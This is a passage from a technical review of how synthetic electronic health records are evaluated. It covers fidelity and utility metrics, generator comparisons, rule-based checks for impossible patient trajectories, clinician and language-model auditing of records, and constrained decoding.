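Resample ranks first or nearly first on every measure of fidelity and utility, but it does not protect patients' privacy. The full diagnosis lists of almost three-quarters of the real patients appear in its "synthetic" file. Chen and colleagues included it as an upper limit on what a generator could achieve, not as a method to use. But a generator that had memorised its training data would score about the same, so a high score could mean either that the model has learned medicine well or that it is copying.

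Resample's utility gap is positive because it copied from the whole dataset, including the patients the researchers used to test the predictors. The researchers also trained CorGAN and medGAN on the whole dataset, which may have improved their results.

The measures agree little in the other rows. medGAN distorted the links between diagnoses far more than any other generator, yet it had the smallest utility gap of the seven. PromptEHR got the frequency of at least one diagnosis wrong by 86 percentage points but preserved correlations almost as well as CorGAN. The format put PromptEHR at a disadvantage because it generates separate visits, which the researchers merged into one list before scoring.

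### SynEHR and its rivals

A more recent comparison keeps the visits separate. *SynEHR* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts general-purpose language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write a patient's next visit. It adds one component that tracks the gaps between visits and another that tracks how diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures go together.

They compared SynEHR with 14 other systems, using perplexity as one of the main measures. Perplexity scores the model itself on real records, not the records it generates:

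perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(record) )

where N is the number of codes in all the records. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain about each code as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely ones. The results for five of the systems on MIMIC-III, with SynEHR in its Llama version, were:

| System | JSD, diagnosis frequency | JSD, gap between visits | Perplexity, diagnoses | Average AUROC, trained on synthetic |
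|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 0.361 | 0.274 | 88.6 | 0.752 |
| PromptEHR | 0.224 | 0.243 | 72.8 | 0.761 |
| MedDiff | 0.134 | 0.071 | 651.4 | 0.735 |
| EHR2Path | 0.042 | 0.271 | 15.7 | 0.813 |
| SynEHR | 0.079 | 0.049 | 16.2 | 0.822 |

The AUROC is an average over predictions of acute respiratory failure, shock and death. SynEHR performs best overall in this comparison, and its clearest advantage is in timing. EHR2Path, a model of patient pathways, matches diagnoses better than SynEHR but gets the gaps between visits badly wrong. MedDiff is a diffusion model, which builds a record by gradually removing random noise. On MIMIC-IV, it came closest to the real diagnosis frequencies but predicted individual patients' diagnoses very poorly, with a perplexity of 703.

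The perplexities may not be fully comparable because, for the language models, Li and colleagues calculated them from the probabilities of tokens, and these models can split a code into several tokens. If a model writes a code as two tokens and gives it a probability of 1 in 225, the perplexity is 225 per code but only 15 per token. Theodorou and colleagues left GANs and several other models out of their perplexity comparison because those models do not give each code a single probability.

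HALO's poor results are hard to reconcile with the R² above 0.9 reported in its own paper. Li and colleagues kept only patients with at least three visits, which left 1,795 in MIMIC-III, and a sample that small favours a system that starts from a pretrained language model. But HALO reproduced diagnosis frequencies no better in MIMIC-IV, where 56,028 patients remained. Each team was testing its own system against rivals, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either team's results.

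Li and colleagues give no score for a predictor trained on real records, so their results rank the systems without showing how much worse each one's synthetic records are for training than real ones. The absolute scores for timing are low. The team trained predictors on synthetic data to say whether a real patient's next visit would come within a week, within 90 days or later. The predictor trained on data from the best SynEHR version scored 0.391 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts the three groups equally. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the groups were equally common. Estimates of the time until the next visit were off by 153 days on average for that version.

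### Rare conditions and small groups

A rare disease hardly affects an overall score. If a dataset has 1,000 codes and a disease with a true frequency of 0.1% is missing from the synthetic records, the average absolute error rises by 0.0001 percentage points. A generator also has few examples of a rare disease to learn from, so it is likely to make its largest errors on the diseases that affect the score least.

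Pang and colleagues looked closely at HIV. The synthetic data had about the right share of HIV patients, 0.7% compared with 0.8%. But all 15 of the HIV drugs they checked were too rare among those patients:

| Drug | Real HIV patients | Synthetic HIV patients |
|---|---|---|
| Emtricitabine | 39.5% | 35.8% |
| Ritonavir | 19.2% | 10.8% |
| Darunavir | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Lopinavir | 5.2% | 2.7% |

Pang and colleagues call the differences slight, and the order of the drugs is roughly right, but someone using these records to study HIV care would conclude that many patients were going without treatment. As in the insulin problem, though less severely, the diagnosis is about as common as it should be but is too weakly linked to the treatment.

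Josling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their HALO-based records. Prediction models trained on the records were about as accurate as those trained on real data, and statistical models fitted to them mostly gave effects of the right size and direction. But the researchers warn against using the records to study relatively rare conditions or to make estimates that have to be precise.

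There is less evidence on groups of patients. Pang and colleagues compared code frequencies separately for women and for patients who had been in hospital, and found reasonable agreement in both groups. Chen and colleagues checked whether the generators ranked in the same order when judged against only men, women, white patients, non-white patients, or patients above or below 50. The order mostly held, except for relative error in code frequencies among patients over 50, where the correlation with the overall ranking was 0.27.

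The cause was newborns, who make up 17% of MIMIC-III. One newborn diagnosis affected 12.3% of all patients but fewer than 0.1% of those over 50, so a generator that had learned the overall rate was wrong by a factor of more than 100 for the older group. The generated records had no ages, so the researchers could not compare older synthetic patients with older real ones. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the generators reproduce any group well. CorGAN, which they rated best for fidelity, matched most of the groups less closely than it matched the whole population.

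## Kinds of implausible trajectory and rules that catch them

A synthetic dataset can score well on fidelity and still contain patients who could not exist. To find them, developers have to check each trajectory individually. The easiest way is to write rules that a computer can apply to every record, for example that a man cannot have a caesarean section. Rules work best where impossible events are easy to distinguish from rare ones.

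### Impossible and merely unusual records

Each of these invented records uses only valid codes, so looking the codes up in the official list would find nothing wrong:

| Kind of failure | Implausible record | Unusual but possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with sex or age | A man of 46 has a caesarean section | A man of 46 has breast cancer |
| Impossible value | Blood pressure of 70/110, with the lower (diastolic) figure above the upper (systolic) one | Blood pressure of 70/40 in a patient in shock |
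| Impossible order | A patient dies on 3 May and sees a family doctor on 9 May | A patient dies on 3 May and the result of an earlier blood test arrives on 4 May |
| Drug without an indication (a reason to prescribe it) | Insulin for a patient with normal blood sugar and no other reason for it | Insulin for a patient without diabetes whose potassium is dangerously high |
| Drug against a contraindication (a reason to avoid it) | Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, during a known pregnancy | Warfarin during pregnancy for a woman with a mechanical heart valve |
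| Endless repetition | Nicotine dependence recorded 40 times in one hospital stay | Diabetes recorded at each of 40 visits |

Escudié and colleagues use cancer to explain why a rule taken from the training data can go wrong. If a dataset contains no men with breast cancer, a rule based on it would reject a man with the disease, even though men can get it. The researchers count prostate cancer in a woman as invalid whatever the dataset contains, but that rule depends on what the hospital means by "sex". A transgender man can be pregnant and a transgender woman can have prostate cancer, so a few real records will look contradictory.

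A rule about organs avoids some of this trouble. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes patient records from medical reference material instead of learning from real patients. One rule is that a patient with an ovarian disease must have ovaries. This rule would also catch a record in which a woman develops an ovarian cyst after having both ovaries removed, which a check on sex would miss.

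Rules about drugs are harder to write because they need a list of accepted reasons for each drug, and doctors sometimes prescribe for reasons not on the list. Rules about the order of events can be tricky too. A tumour cannot shrink in March in response to chemotherapy that began in June, but a record may give the date someone entered an event rather than the date it happened.

A record can be implausibly repetitive even when each entry is fine by itself. In *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency*, Zhou, Catic and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer called Coogee on MIMIC-IV. Clinicians who read its output noticed that major depressive disorder and nicotine dependence kept recurring. *EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which simulated hospital stays did not end. Its model generates a stay one hour at a time, and discharge is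 rare compared with routine readings. In one test, only 51% of simulated stays ended within a realistic limit. After the researchers added a countdown of the remaining hours, which the model estimates itself, all of them did.

### A blood test that cannot be right

One of Coogee's published records describes a woman in her late seventies who has heart bypass surgery. Her blood pH, normally between 7.35 and 7.45, is 7.41 at 9:58 one morning, 7.89 at 10:48 and 7.47 at 11:30. A pH of 7.89 is so extreme that a simple range limit would probably flag it, but a rule that compares several results gives stronger evidence. Blood pH depends on bicarbonate and on the pressure of carbon dioxide:

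pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure) )

At 10:48 the record gives a pH of 7.89, a carbon dioxide pressure of 32 mmHg and a total carbon dioxide of 26 mEq/L. The last two readings imply a bicarbonate of about 25 mEq/L and, by the Henderson-Hasselbalch equation, a pH of 7.52. The equation matches the pH in the record's five other complete sets of readings to within 0.02, so the 7.89 is clearly inconsistent with the other two readings.

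This mistake may have come from the step that turns the transformer's output back into numbers, rather than from the transformer itself. Like ETHOS, Coogee writes each test result as a decile, and a pH of 7.52 would plausibly fall in the top one. The later step then draws a number uniformly from that decile's range. If a few extreme or mistaken readings made the top decile run from 7.48 to 7.95, three-quarters of the draws would be above 7.60, although hardly any real patients have a pH that high. Despite the mistake, reviewers gave this record an average of 7.7 out of 10 for realism.

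### Why training allows contradictions

Training has no special penalty for contradictions. The loss at each position is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next event. Suppose a model gives pregnancy codes a combined probability of 0.1% throughout men's records, where it should be almost zero. This lowers the probability of the actual next event by 0.1% of its value and adds about 0.001 to the loss at each position. Raising the probability of a common event from 40% to 41% reduces the loss by 0.025 where that event occurs, or 25 times as much. Training therefore does far more to improve common predictions than to remove the small remaining probability of absurd ones.

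The model also cannot rule out an event, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Nucleus sampling removes the least likely tokens, but a contradictory token survives if the model gives it a high enough probability. Zhou and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 98% and still needed a separate step to remove records such as those of men with pregnancy-related procedures.

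One error can lead to others. If a man's record contains a pregnancy code, the model may then generate codes for an ultrasound scan and a delivery, because pregnancy codes often follow one another in real records. The token for his sex may be hundreds of positions back, and in some models it drops out of the context window.

Small error rates also add up over a record, as they do over a long simulation. If each token has an independent chance q of breaking a rule, the chance that a record of n tokens contains at least one violation is

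1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of a violation per token | 337 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The median ETHOS record is about 337 tokens long, and the model's window holds 2,048. For only 1% of 1,000-token records to contain a violation, the error rate would have to be about one token in 100,000. Synthetic records of very sick patients tend to be the longest, so they are the most likely to contain a contradiction.

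Real violations are unlikely to be independent. If they came in groups of ten, as they might after a man's first pregnancy code, an overall rate of 0.1% per token would affect about 10% of 1,000-token records instead of 63%. The formula is therefore only a guide, so developers should count both the records that contain a violation and the tokens that cause one.

### Writing the rules

Patient-Zero has one of the fuller published lists of rules. Lai and colleagues divide them into eight types:

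| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Height, temperature and heart rate must be physically possible |
| Demographic | A childhood disease requires a patient of the right age |
| Anatomical | A disease of an organ requires that organ |
| Disease-specific | Examination findings must suit the disease's subtype and severity |
| Comorbidity | A patient cannot have two diagnoses that exclude each other |
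| Temporal | Symptoms come before diagnosis, diagnosis before its treatment, and treatment before response |
| Physiological | A laboratory result must suit the disease and its severity |
| Cross-variable | Body mass index must agree with height and weight |

Some rules need only arithmetic. A patient who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms has a body mass index of 27.7, so a recorded value of 35 is wrong. Others need medical knowledge, because a rule that rejected every result outside the healthy range would reject most sick patients. Patient-Zero instead sets a range for each disease and severity. Under such a rule, an HbA1c of 9% would fail for a patient without diabetes but pass for one whose diabetes is poorly controlled.

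Patient-Zero builds a record in stages and checks each stage before starting the next. When a check fails, the system usually draws the value again or rewrites that part. Lai and colleagues tested these checks on sets of 200 records. The full system scored 95.9 out of 100 for consistency, compared with 92.3 when it checked only the finished record and 88.6 without the fixed rules. Checking early helps because later parts of a record build on earlier ones.

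These rules must be adapted for hospital data. In Coogee's bypass record, all 12 diagnoses, including type 2 diabetes, appear at the end of the stay, more than a day after the patient's first insulin. This order is normal in MIMIC-IV because staff assign diagnosis codes after discharge, but a rule requiring diagnosis before treatment would flag the insulin. For this kind of data, the rule should accept a matching diagnosis anywhere in the stay.

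Developers can also build a rule into the generator. Coogee allows only a decile token after the name of a laboratory test, and it allows decile tokens nowhere else. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates daily readings from wearable devices and keeps them within fixed physiological limits. Its audit covers conformance (whether the data have the right form), completeness and plausibility. Once a generator enforces a rule, its output always passes that rule, so a perfect score is no longer evidence that the model has learned any medicine.

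### Sex and cancer codes

The clearest published results for a single rule come from the German cancer registry data, where Escudié and colleagues checked sex against 15 three-character codes for tumours of the sex organs. The rule fits in one sentence: flag a man with C51 to C58, D06 or D39, and flag a woman with C60 to C63 or D40. No row in the real data broke it. The seven generators did much less consistently:

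| Generator | Type | Rows that break the rule | Forbidden combinations generated, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT | Fine-tuned language model | 0.00% | 0 |
| PrivSyn | Statistical model | 0.00% | 8 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion model | 0.02% | 15 |
| TableDiffusion | Diffusion model | 0.02% | 3 |
| TVAE | Variational autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds records | 0.19% | 11 |
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.57% | 15 |
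| PGM | Statistical model | 7.97% | 15 |

PGM matched the frequency of single codes almost perfectly, but about 80,000 of its million patients had a cancer that did not fit their sex. PrivSyn's rate of these errors rounds to zero, but it generated eight of the forbidden combinations, in fewer than 50 rows altogether.

GReaT generated only 10,000 rows, so even if a check finds no violations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 3/n for n records). That is not enough to show that GReaT is better than TabDDPM. TableDiffusion left out about 30% of the categories in the real data, which may have lowered its violation rate, since a model that never generates ovarian cancer can't assign it to a male patient.

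The denominator matters too. Suppose that 1,000 of a million synthetic patients have cancer of the vulva and half of them are men. Only 0.05% of all patients break the rule, but 50% of the vulvar cancers are wrong. The tutorial *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* measures errors per diagnosis, which would expose this problem. It takes the three most common diagnoses that occur in only one sex in the real data, calculates the share of each that the generator gives to the other sex, and averages the three shares.

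Escudié and colleagues also checked age, using the ages of the youngest and oldest real patients with each cancer as limits. At most 0.06% of any generator's rows broke this rule. Some of the flagged patients may be possible, because a real patient could be younger or older than anyone with that cancer in the registry.

The frequencies of single codes reveal little about such contradictions. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, tested five GANs and a baseline that drew each feature independently, using data from two American medical centres. The baseline matched single frequencies best at both centres, but it was the worst of the six methods on contradictions between sex and diagnosis at one centre and among the worst two at the other.

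Neither study tested transformers that generate long trajectories. Each row of the registry data has only ten columns, while a trajectory with hundreds of events gives a model many more chances to contradict the patient's sex.

### Why real records break rules

A developer should run every rule on held-out patients before trusting it, because real records also violate rules. Some violations are errors, like the discharges dated before admission that Renc and colleagues found in MIMIC-IV. Others occur because the record is incomplete. For example, a patient's record may show insulin but no diabetes diagnosis if another hospital diagnosed her.

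Preparing the data can create further contradictions. Coogee's bypass patient has one code for angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) and another for coronary artery disease "without angina pectoris". This contradiction may well come from the training data rather than from a failure of the model. The older ICD-9 system used separate codes for angina and for the arterial disease. Zhou and colleagues converted ICD-9 codes to ICD-10, and converting each code separately can produce this pair in a real patient's record.

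The right baseline is therefore the violation rate in comparable real records, which is above zero for most rules. The real records should be of similar length, since a longer record has more chances to break a rule. If 4% of real patients on insulin have no recorded reason for it, a generator with a rate of 9% is adding errors of its own. A rate of zero would also be suspicious, because it would mean the synthetic records are more complete than the real ones.

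Strictly impossible trajectories can come from errors in the real data. If 0.1% of real patients have a clinic visit recorded after their death, a faithful generator will learn to reproduce that error. This may be useful for testing hospital software on messy data, but a researcher studying survival would be better off without it.

### Fewer violations or smoother patients

For EHR2Path, Pellegrini and colleagues simulated 24 hours of care for patients in MIMIC-IV and compared the results with matching periods from real held-out patients. For vital signs and laboratory tests, they flagged values outside the 1st to 99th percentile of real values for each measurement. They also flagged changes between consecutive readings that were larger than 99% of real changes.

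| Data | Values out of range: generated | Values out of range: real | Large jumps: generated | Large jumps: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department vital signs | 0.47% | 1.07% | 0.39% | 1.08% |
| Intensive care vital signs | 0.28% | 1.69% | 0.08% | 0.98% |
| Hospital laboratory tests | 0.23% | 1.55% | 2.69% | 4.58% |

The limits are set so that about 2% of real values fall outside the 1st to 99th percentile and about 1% of real changes exceed the limit for jumps. The actual share of values out of range is somewhat below 2%, probably in part because many readings sit exactly on a limit, such as oxygen saturation at its maximum of 100%. A flag in this table therefore marks an unusual value, and most flagged real values are presumably correct.

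In the intensive care data, values out of range were six times as common in real patients as in generated ones, and large jumps were 12 times as common. These figures are evidence against Pellegrini and colleagues' conclusion that the generated trajectories behave much like the real data. Intensive care patients do have sudden falls in blood pressure and dangerous heart rates, and a simulation that seldom produces them omits some of the events that matter most. A low violation rate doesn't show that a simulation is realistic, because a program that gave every patient a constant heart rate of 80 and a blood pressure of 120/80 would have no violations.

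Another test in the same paper suggests that the simulated patients are too stable. Pellegrini and colleagues simulated one future for each of 500 intensive care patients, half of whom died within 24 hours. The simulations included a death for only 16% of the patients who died and 2% of those who survived. This is weaker evidence than the missing jumps, because a single random future will miss many deaths even if the model's probabilities are right.

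The blood pressure check is closer to a test of impossibility. It requires the systolic pressure to be at least as high as the diastolic, and the mean pressure to lie between them. No generated reading failed, while 0.17% of the real intensive care readings did. Here the lower rate is a real improvement, since no patient's diastolic pressure exceeds the systolic. Some of the real failures may come from averaging the readings within each hour. If a patient's pressure collapses, the hour's only reading of mean pressure may come from after the fall, and its systolic and diastolic readings from before.

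For drugs, Pellegrini and colleagues counted how often each treatment started or stopped, and flagged periods with more changes than 99% of real ones. In intensive care, 1.9% of generated periods had too many changes, compared with 1.0% of real ones. On ordinary wards, the rates were 0.0% for generated periods and 0.8% for real ones. With about 500 simulations for each task, the differences amount to only a few patients and could be due to chance. The intensive care result is still worth following up, because this is the only check on which the generated patients did worse than the real ones. Limits on single values also cannot detect a drug being started and stopped too often.

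## Review by clinicians and language models, and filtering

Rules catch only the contradictions that someone thought to write down. A clinician who reads a whole record can notice others, such as a treatment course that makes no sense for the patient, but reading takes time and a synthetic dataset may contain thousands of records. In a March 2026 study of their generator Coogee, Zhou and colleagues asked three clinicians to read a small sample and used a language model to screen records in bulk. They conclude that the screening makes the simulations "logically sound", but their tables support a weaker claim.

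### What Coogee generates

Zhou and colleagues trained Coogee, a transformer with 50 million parameters, on records from 146,377 patients in MIMIC-IV. Every code has its own token, so the vocabulary has 31,901 tokens, including 18,837 diagnoses and 11,360 procedures. For each of 18,071 held-out patients, the researchers gave the model the person's age, sex, ethnicity, marital status and year of admission. The model then generated a record until it produced a token for death or the end of the record.

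Code frequencies in the synthetic data closely match those in the real data, with an R² of 0.99 for single codes and 0.94 for pairs of codes, both within a visit and across consecutive visits. Timing is also close, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of at most 0.06 for the gaps between events, the length of stay and the gaps between visits. However, the median gap between visits is 122 days in the synthetic data and 85 in the real data.

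Zhou and colleagues also report that the average difference between real and synthetic code probabilities is 0.00. If these probabilities are shares of all events, any generator would get this result, because both sets of shares add up to 1. The spread of the differences is more informative. The limits meant to contain 95% of them are plus and minus 0.019 percentage points. With almost 32,000 tokens, the average share is only 0.003%, so an error within those limits could be six times the average share.

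### Reading for the story and checking the rules

Each clinician read 20 real and 20 synthetic records without knowing which were which, and scored each record for realism from 1 (clearly artificial) to 10 (indistinguishable from a real record). The work took them between 5 and 30 hours.

Two of the three reviewers judged whether the diagnoses, tests and treatments made sense as one patient's history. On average, they scored synthetic records 1.3 and 1.5 points lower than real ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The third reviewer checked specifics, such as whether the patient's age and sex fitted the diagnoses and whether the anion gap, a measure of the balance of salts in the blood, was within a plausible range. This reviewer gave a score of at least 6 to all 20 real records but to only eight of the synthetic ones.

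Zhou and colleagues conclude that a reader who follows the story will often accept an invalid record. That is plausible, but the study had only one rule-checker, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The story readers may also have noticed more than the significance tests indicate, because with 20 records in each group, such a test would miss a true difference of the observed size more than half the time.

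The study's main finding is that the clinicians found inconsistencies in 45–60% of the synthetic records. The upper figure matches the 12 records that the rule-checker scored below 6, so a record seems to have counted as inconsistent if it got a low score. Real records can get low scores too. One story reader gave real records an average of only 6.3, with a standard deviation of 2.65, which suggests that over a third of them scored below 6.

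Clinicians in another study were even more suspicious of real cases. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes tests of an AI assistant on real and synthetic cases. Clinicians recognised the synthetic cases in 86.4% of 110 judgements, but the real ones in only 63.5% of 597. They called a case synthetic 313 times and were right 95 times. The cases included conversation transcripts, where suspiciously polished language was one clue, so the rates may differ for coded records. Still, the number of synthetic records a reviewer rejects means little without the number of real ones they reject.

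### A language model as auditor

To screen records in bulk, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model that they ran locally. They prompted the model to act as a chief medical officer and gave it each patient's record as a table of times, codes, values and descriptions. They asked it to check whether the diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results made sense together and fit the patient's age and sex, and whether their order and timing were realistic. The model returned a score from 1 to 10 with a short explanation, and only records that scored at least 7 stayed in the dataset.

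Three other language models, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen-3-Max, scored the same 40 records as the clinicians. All three gave the synthetic records clearly lower scores than the real ones. Their agreement with the rule-checking clinician, on a scale where 1 means identical scores, was 0.34, 0.56 and 0.61 respectively. By a common rule of thumb this is poor to moderate, though Zhou and colleagues call it high. They report neither these figures for Qwen3-30B, the model that does the filtering, nor the share of records it rejected.

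From the other models' scores, we can roughly estimate that a cut-off of 7 would keep about 27% of the synthetic records and 70% of the real ones. This assumes that Qwen3-30B scored records as Qwen-3-Max did and that the scores followed a bell curve. If it scored them as GPT-5 did, the cut-off would keep only about 40% of the real records.

Language models can also miss what a clinician would catch. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a small test on synthetic training material for medical chatbots, in which a clinician and two language models checked the same 60 items:

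| Problem | Items the clinician flagged | Of these, found by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Of these, found by Gemma 4 | Kappa, Gemini | Kappa, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Each model missed more than half of the clinician's 24 flags. The numbers are small and come from only one clinician, and stronger models are now available, so a current model might do better. A developer would have to test its performance on patient records before relying on it.

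Some errors can be found only by comparing records. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NHS England in which GPT-4o writes hospital notes for invented patients. The system gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. The allergy is plausible in any single record, so an auditor that checks records individually has no reason to reject it. The team fixed this by drawing allergies at random according to their national frequency. They also warn that language models used as judges can favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first.

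### Scores before and after the audit

For the second round, Zhou and colleagues gave the reviewers synthetic records that had passed the audit, again mixed with real ones. The effect size in this table is the difference between the average real and synthetic scores, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

| Reviewer | Real, before | Synthetic, before | Effect size, before | Real, after | Synthetic, after | Effect size, after |
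|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1, story | 7.45 | 6.15 | 0.59 | 6.45 | 6.00 | 0.18 |
| Clinician 2, story | 6.30 | 4.80 | 0.55 | 5.50 | 4.05 | 0.59 |
| Clinician 3, rules | 8.10 | 5.60 | 1.60 | 6.90 | 5.80 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 6.25 | 4.80 | 1.13 | 6.10 | 5.15 | 0.71 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.25 | 4.85 | 1.50 | 8.05 | 5.75 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 7.50 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 7.15 | 6.70 | 0.20 |

For the rule-checking clinician, the gap between real and synthetic records shrank from 2.50 points to 1.10, but 1.20 points of that change came from lower scores for the real records and only 0.20 from higher scores for the synthetic ones. Clinician 1 scored the synthetic records slightly lower after the audit, so the gap narrowed only because their scores for the real records fell. For Clinician 2, the effect size rose slightly. The abstract's range of effect sizes before the audit, 0.59 to 1.60, leaves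 out Clinician 2's 0.55.

A more favourable reading is that the clinicians may have become stricter between rounds. The language models gave the real records nearly the same scores in both rounds, so those records had probably not become less realistic. If so, synthetic records that held their score had improved relative to the real ones. By this reasoning, the rule-checker's scores show an improvement of 1.40 points, about twice its standard error, while Clinician 2's show one of 0.05. Mixing real, audited and unaudited records in a single session would have resolved the question, because any change in strictness would have affected all three groups equally.

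The rule-checker gave 13 of the 20 audited records a score of at least 6, up from 8 before the audit, but the samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance. This clinician, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could still tell the two groups apart.

The best evidence for the audit comes from the language models' scores. After the audit, synthetic records scored 0.35 points higher with GPT-5 and 0.90 points higher with Gemini-3-Pro, neither of which is related to the auditor. The gain was larger, 1.40 points, with Qwen-3-Max, which belongs to the same model family as the auditor. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship may explain part of the result. The audit probably removes some bad records, but there is little sign that the clinicians found the remaining ones better.

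### Predictions and privacy

The abstract also states that prediction models trained on audited records "matched or even exceeded real-data performance". When Zhou and colleagues tested the models on real patients, the AUROC was lower with synthetic training data on three of the four tasks:

| Prediction | Trained on real records | Trained on synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| 25 groups of diseases | 0.96 | 0.91 |
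| Death in hospital | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Length of stay | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The difference for readmission is well within the margin of error. For death in hospital, Zhou and colleagues point out that the model trained on synthetic records had a recall of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on real records. But a model can reach a high recall by flagging almost everyone. If the reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, refer to deaths, they imply that 54% of the patients flagged by the model trained on synthetic records died, compared with 69% for the other model.

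The privacy results look reassuring. An attempt to identify which patients were in the training data was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, though a weak attack can fail even when a model leaks information about its training data. An attempt to infer unknown facts about patients had an F1 score of 0.16 with the synthetic records and 0.19 with real ones.

### Clinicians' ratings of other models

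For the original Foresight paper, five clinicians wrote 34 invented patient histories, and Foresight forecast five possible disorders for each. The clinicians judged 33 of the 34 top forecasts relevant, and 150 of all 170. Kraljevic and colleagues had them rate relevance instead of accuracy because the clinicians often disagreed about which forecast was the most correct. Their overall agreement on relevance was 86%. Of the forecasts on which all five agreed, 93% were relevant, compared with 61% of those on which only three agreed.

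These results cover only one step of a trajectory. Kraljevic and colleagues also used Foresight to generate longer timelines for a 43-year-old woman, but they report no ratings of those timelines.

Relevance is also a doubtful standard for synthetic records. Kraljevic and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts cataracts for an older patient with crushing chest pain. The forecast doesn't help a doctor treat the chest pain, but real records contain many such unrelated diagnoses. A generator that produced only relevant events would omit them and make patients' histories unrealistically neat.

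In *InterGenEHR+*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate whole trajectories. A clinician describes a scenario in plain language, and a language model turns the description into numerical settings for a separate diffusion model, which generates the whole trajectory together rather than event by event. The training data came from 874 patients whose lungs were failing and who needed a machine to oxygenate their blood outside the body.

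Four clinicians rated generated trajectories for ten scenarios, such as acute kidney injury or a sudden drop in blood oxygen, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.10 for clinical plausibility, 4.20 for whether the values were physiologically possible, and 3.68 for how well the trajectory matched the request. The clinicians did not rate any real patients' trajectories, so how good these scores are cannot be judged.

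Yang and colleagues report that the scores of any two clinicians were usually within a point of each other, but most scores were close to 4, so this much agreement could arise by chance. If each clinician had scored physiological possibility at random, with a 13% chance of giving a 3, 54% a 4 and 33% a 5, the average and spread would have been about the same as in the study. Two clinicians would have agreed exactly 42% of the time and been within a point 91% of the time. The actual figures were 38% and 93%, so these ratings provide hardly any evidence that the clinicians could tell a better trajectory from a worse one.

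The step that interprets the request can also fail. For acute kidney injury, the language model specified a rise in creatinine from 2 to 150 mg/dL, although the system's upper limit is 20. A range check catches this error. For a patient who had difficulty clearing carbon dioxide, the model produced a scenario called "ECMO improvement over 48 hours" in which carbon dioxide fell. A range check could miss this error because every value could be within range, which is one reason the system prompts a clinician to confirm the settings before it generates anything.

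In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* (2025), Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues had five kidney specialists review 25 short profiles, some from real patients and some from several generators. Ballyk and colleagues report that their two GANs did about as well as real data, but each generator can have contributed only a handful of the profiles.

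The share of profiles judged realistic also depends heavily on how the study combines reviewers' verdicts. Its strict rule counts a profile as unrealistic if even one specialist calls it unrealistic, while its relaxed rule counts a profile as realistic if at least one specialist calls it realistic. If each specialist independently doubted a fifth of the real profiles, the strict rule would mark 67% of them as unrealistic, and the relaxed rule would pass nearly all of them.

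### Restricting the next token

A developer can stop the model from writing bad records instead of removing them afterwards. At each step, the computer sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Coogee does this for laboratory results.

This guarantees that no record breaks the rule at that step, but it changes how often other events appear in the records. Suppose a model is writing a man's record. It gives nausea a probability of 10% and back pain 90%. After nausea, it gives a pregnancy code a probability of 50%, because the two often occur together in the training data, and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, the other 50%. After back pain, every continuation is valid.

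| Outcome | No restriction | Invalid records rejected | Invalid tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea, then pregnancy | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Nausea, then gastritis | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Back pain | 90% | 94.7% | 90% |

Blocking the pregnancy code doubles the rate of gastritis. When the computer chose nausea, it did not take into account that half of what usually follows would be forbidden. To keep the model's own proportions among valid records, the probability of each token v would have to be

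P(v | history, valid record) = P(v | history) × P(valid ending | history, v) / P(valid ending | history)

Blocking tokens checks only whether a valid ending is still possible, not how likely one is. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) formally states this difference for language models. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates it with a model that gives equal probability to 17 valid strings. Each string should keep a probability of 1/17, but blocking tokens makes the probabilities unequal.

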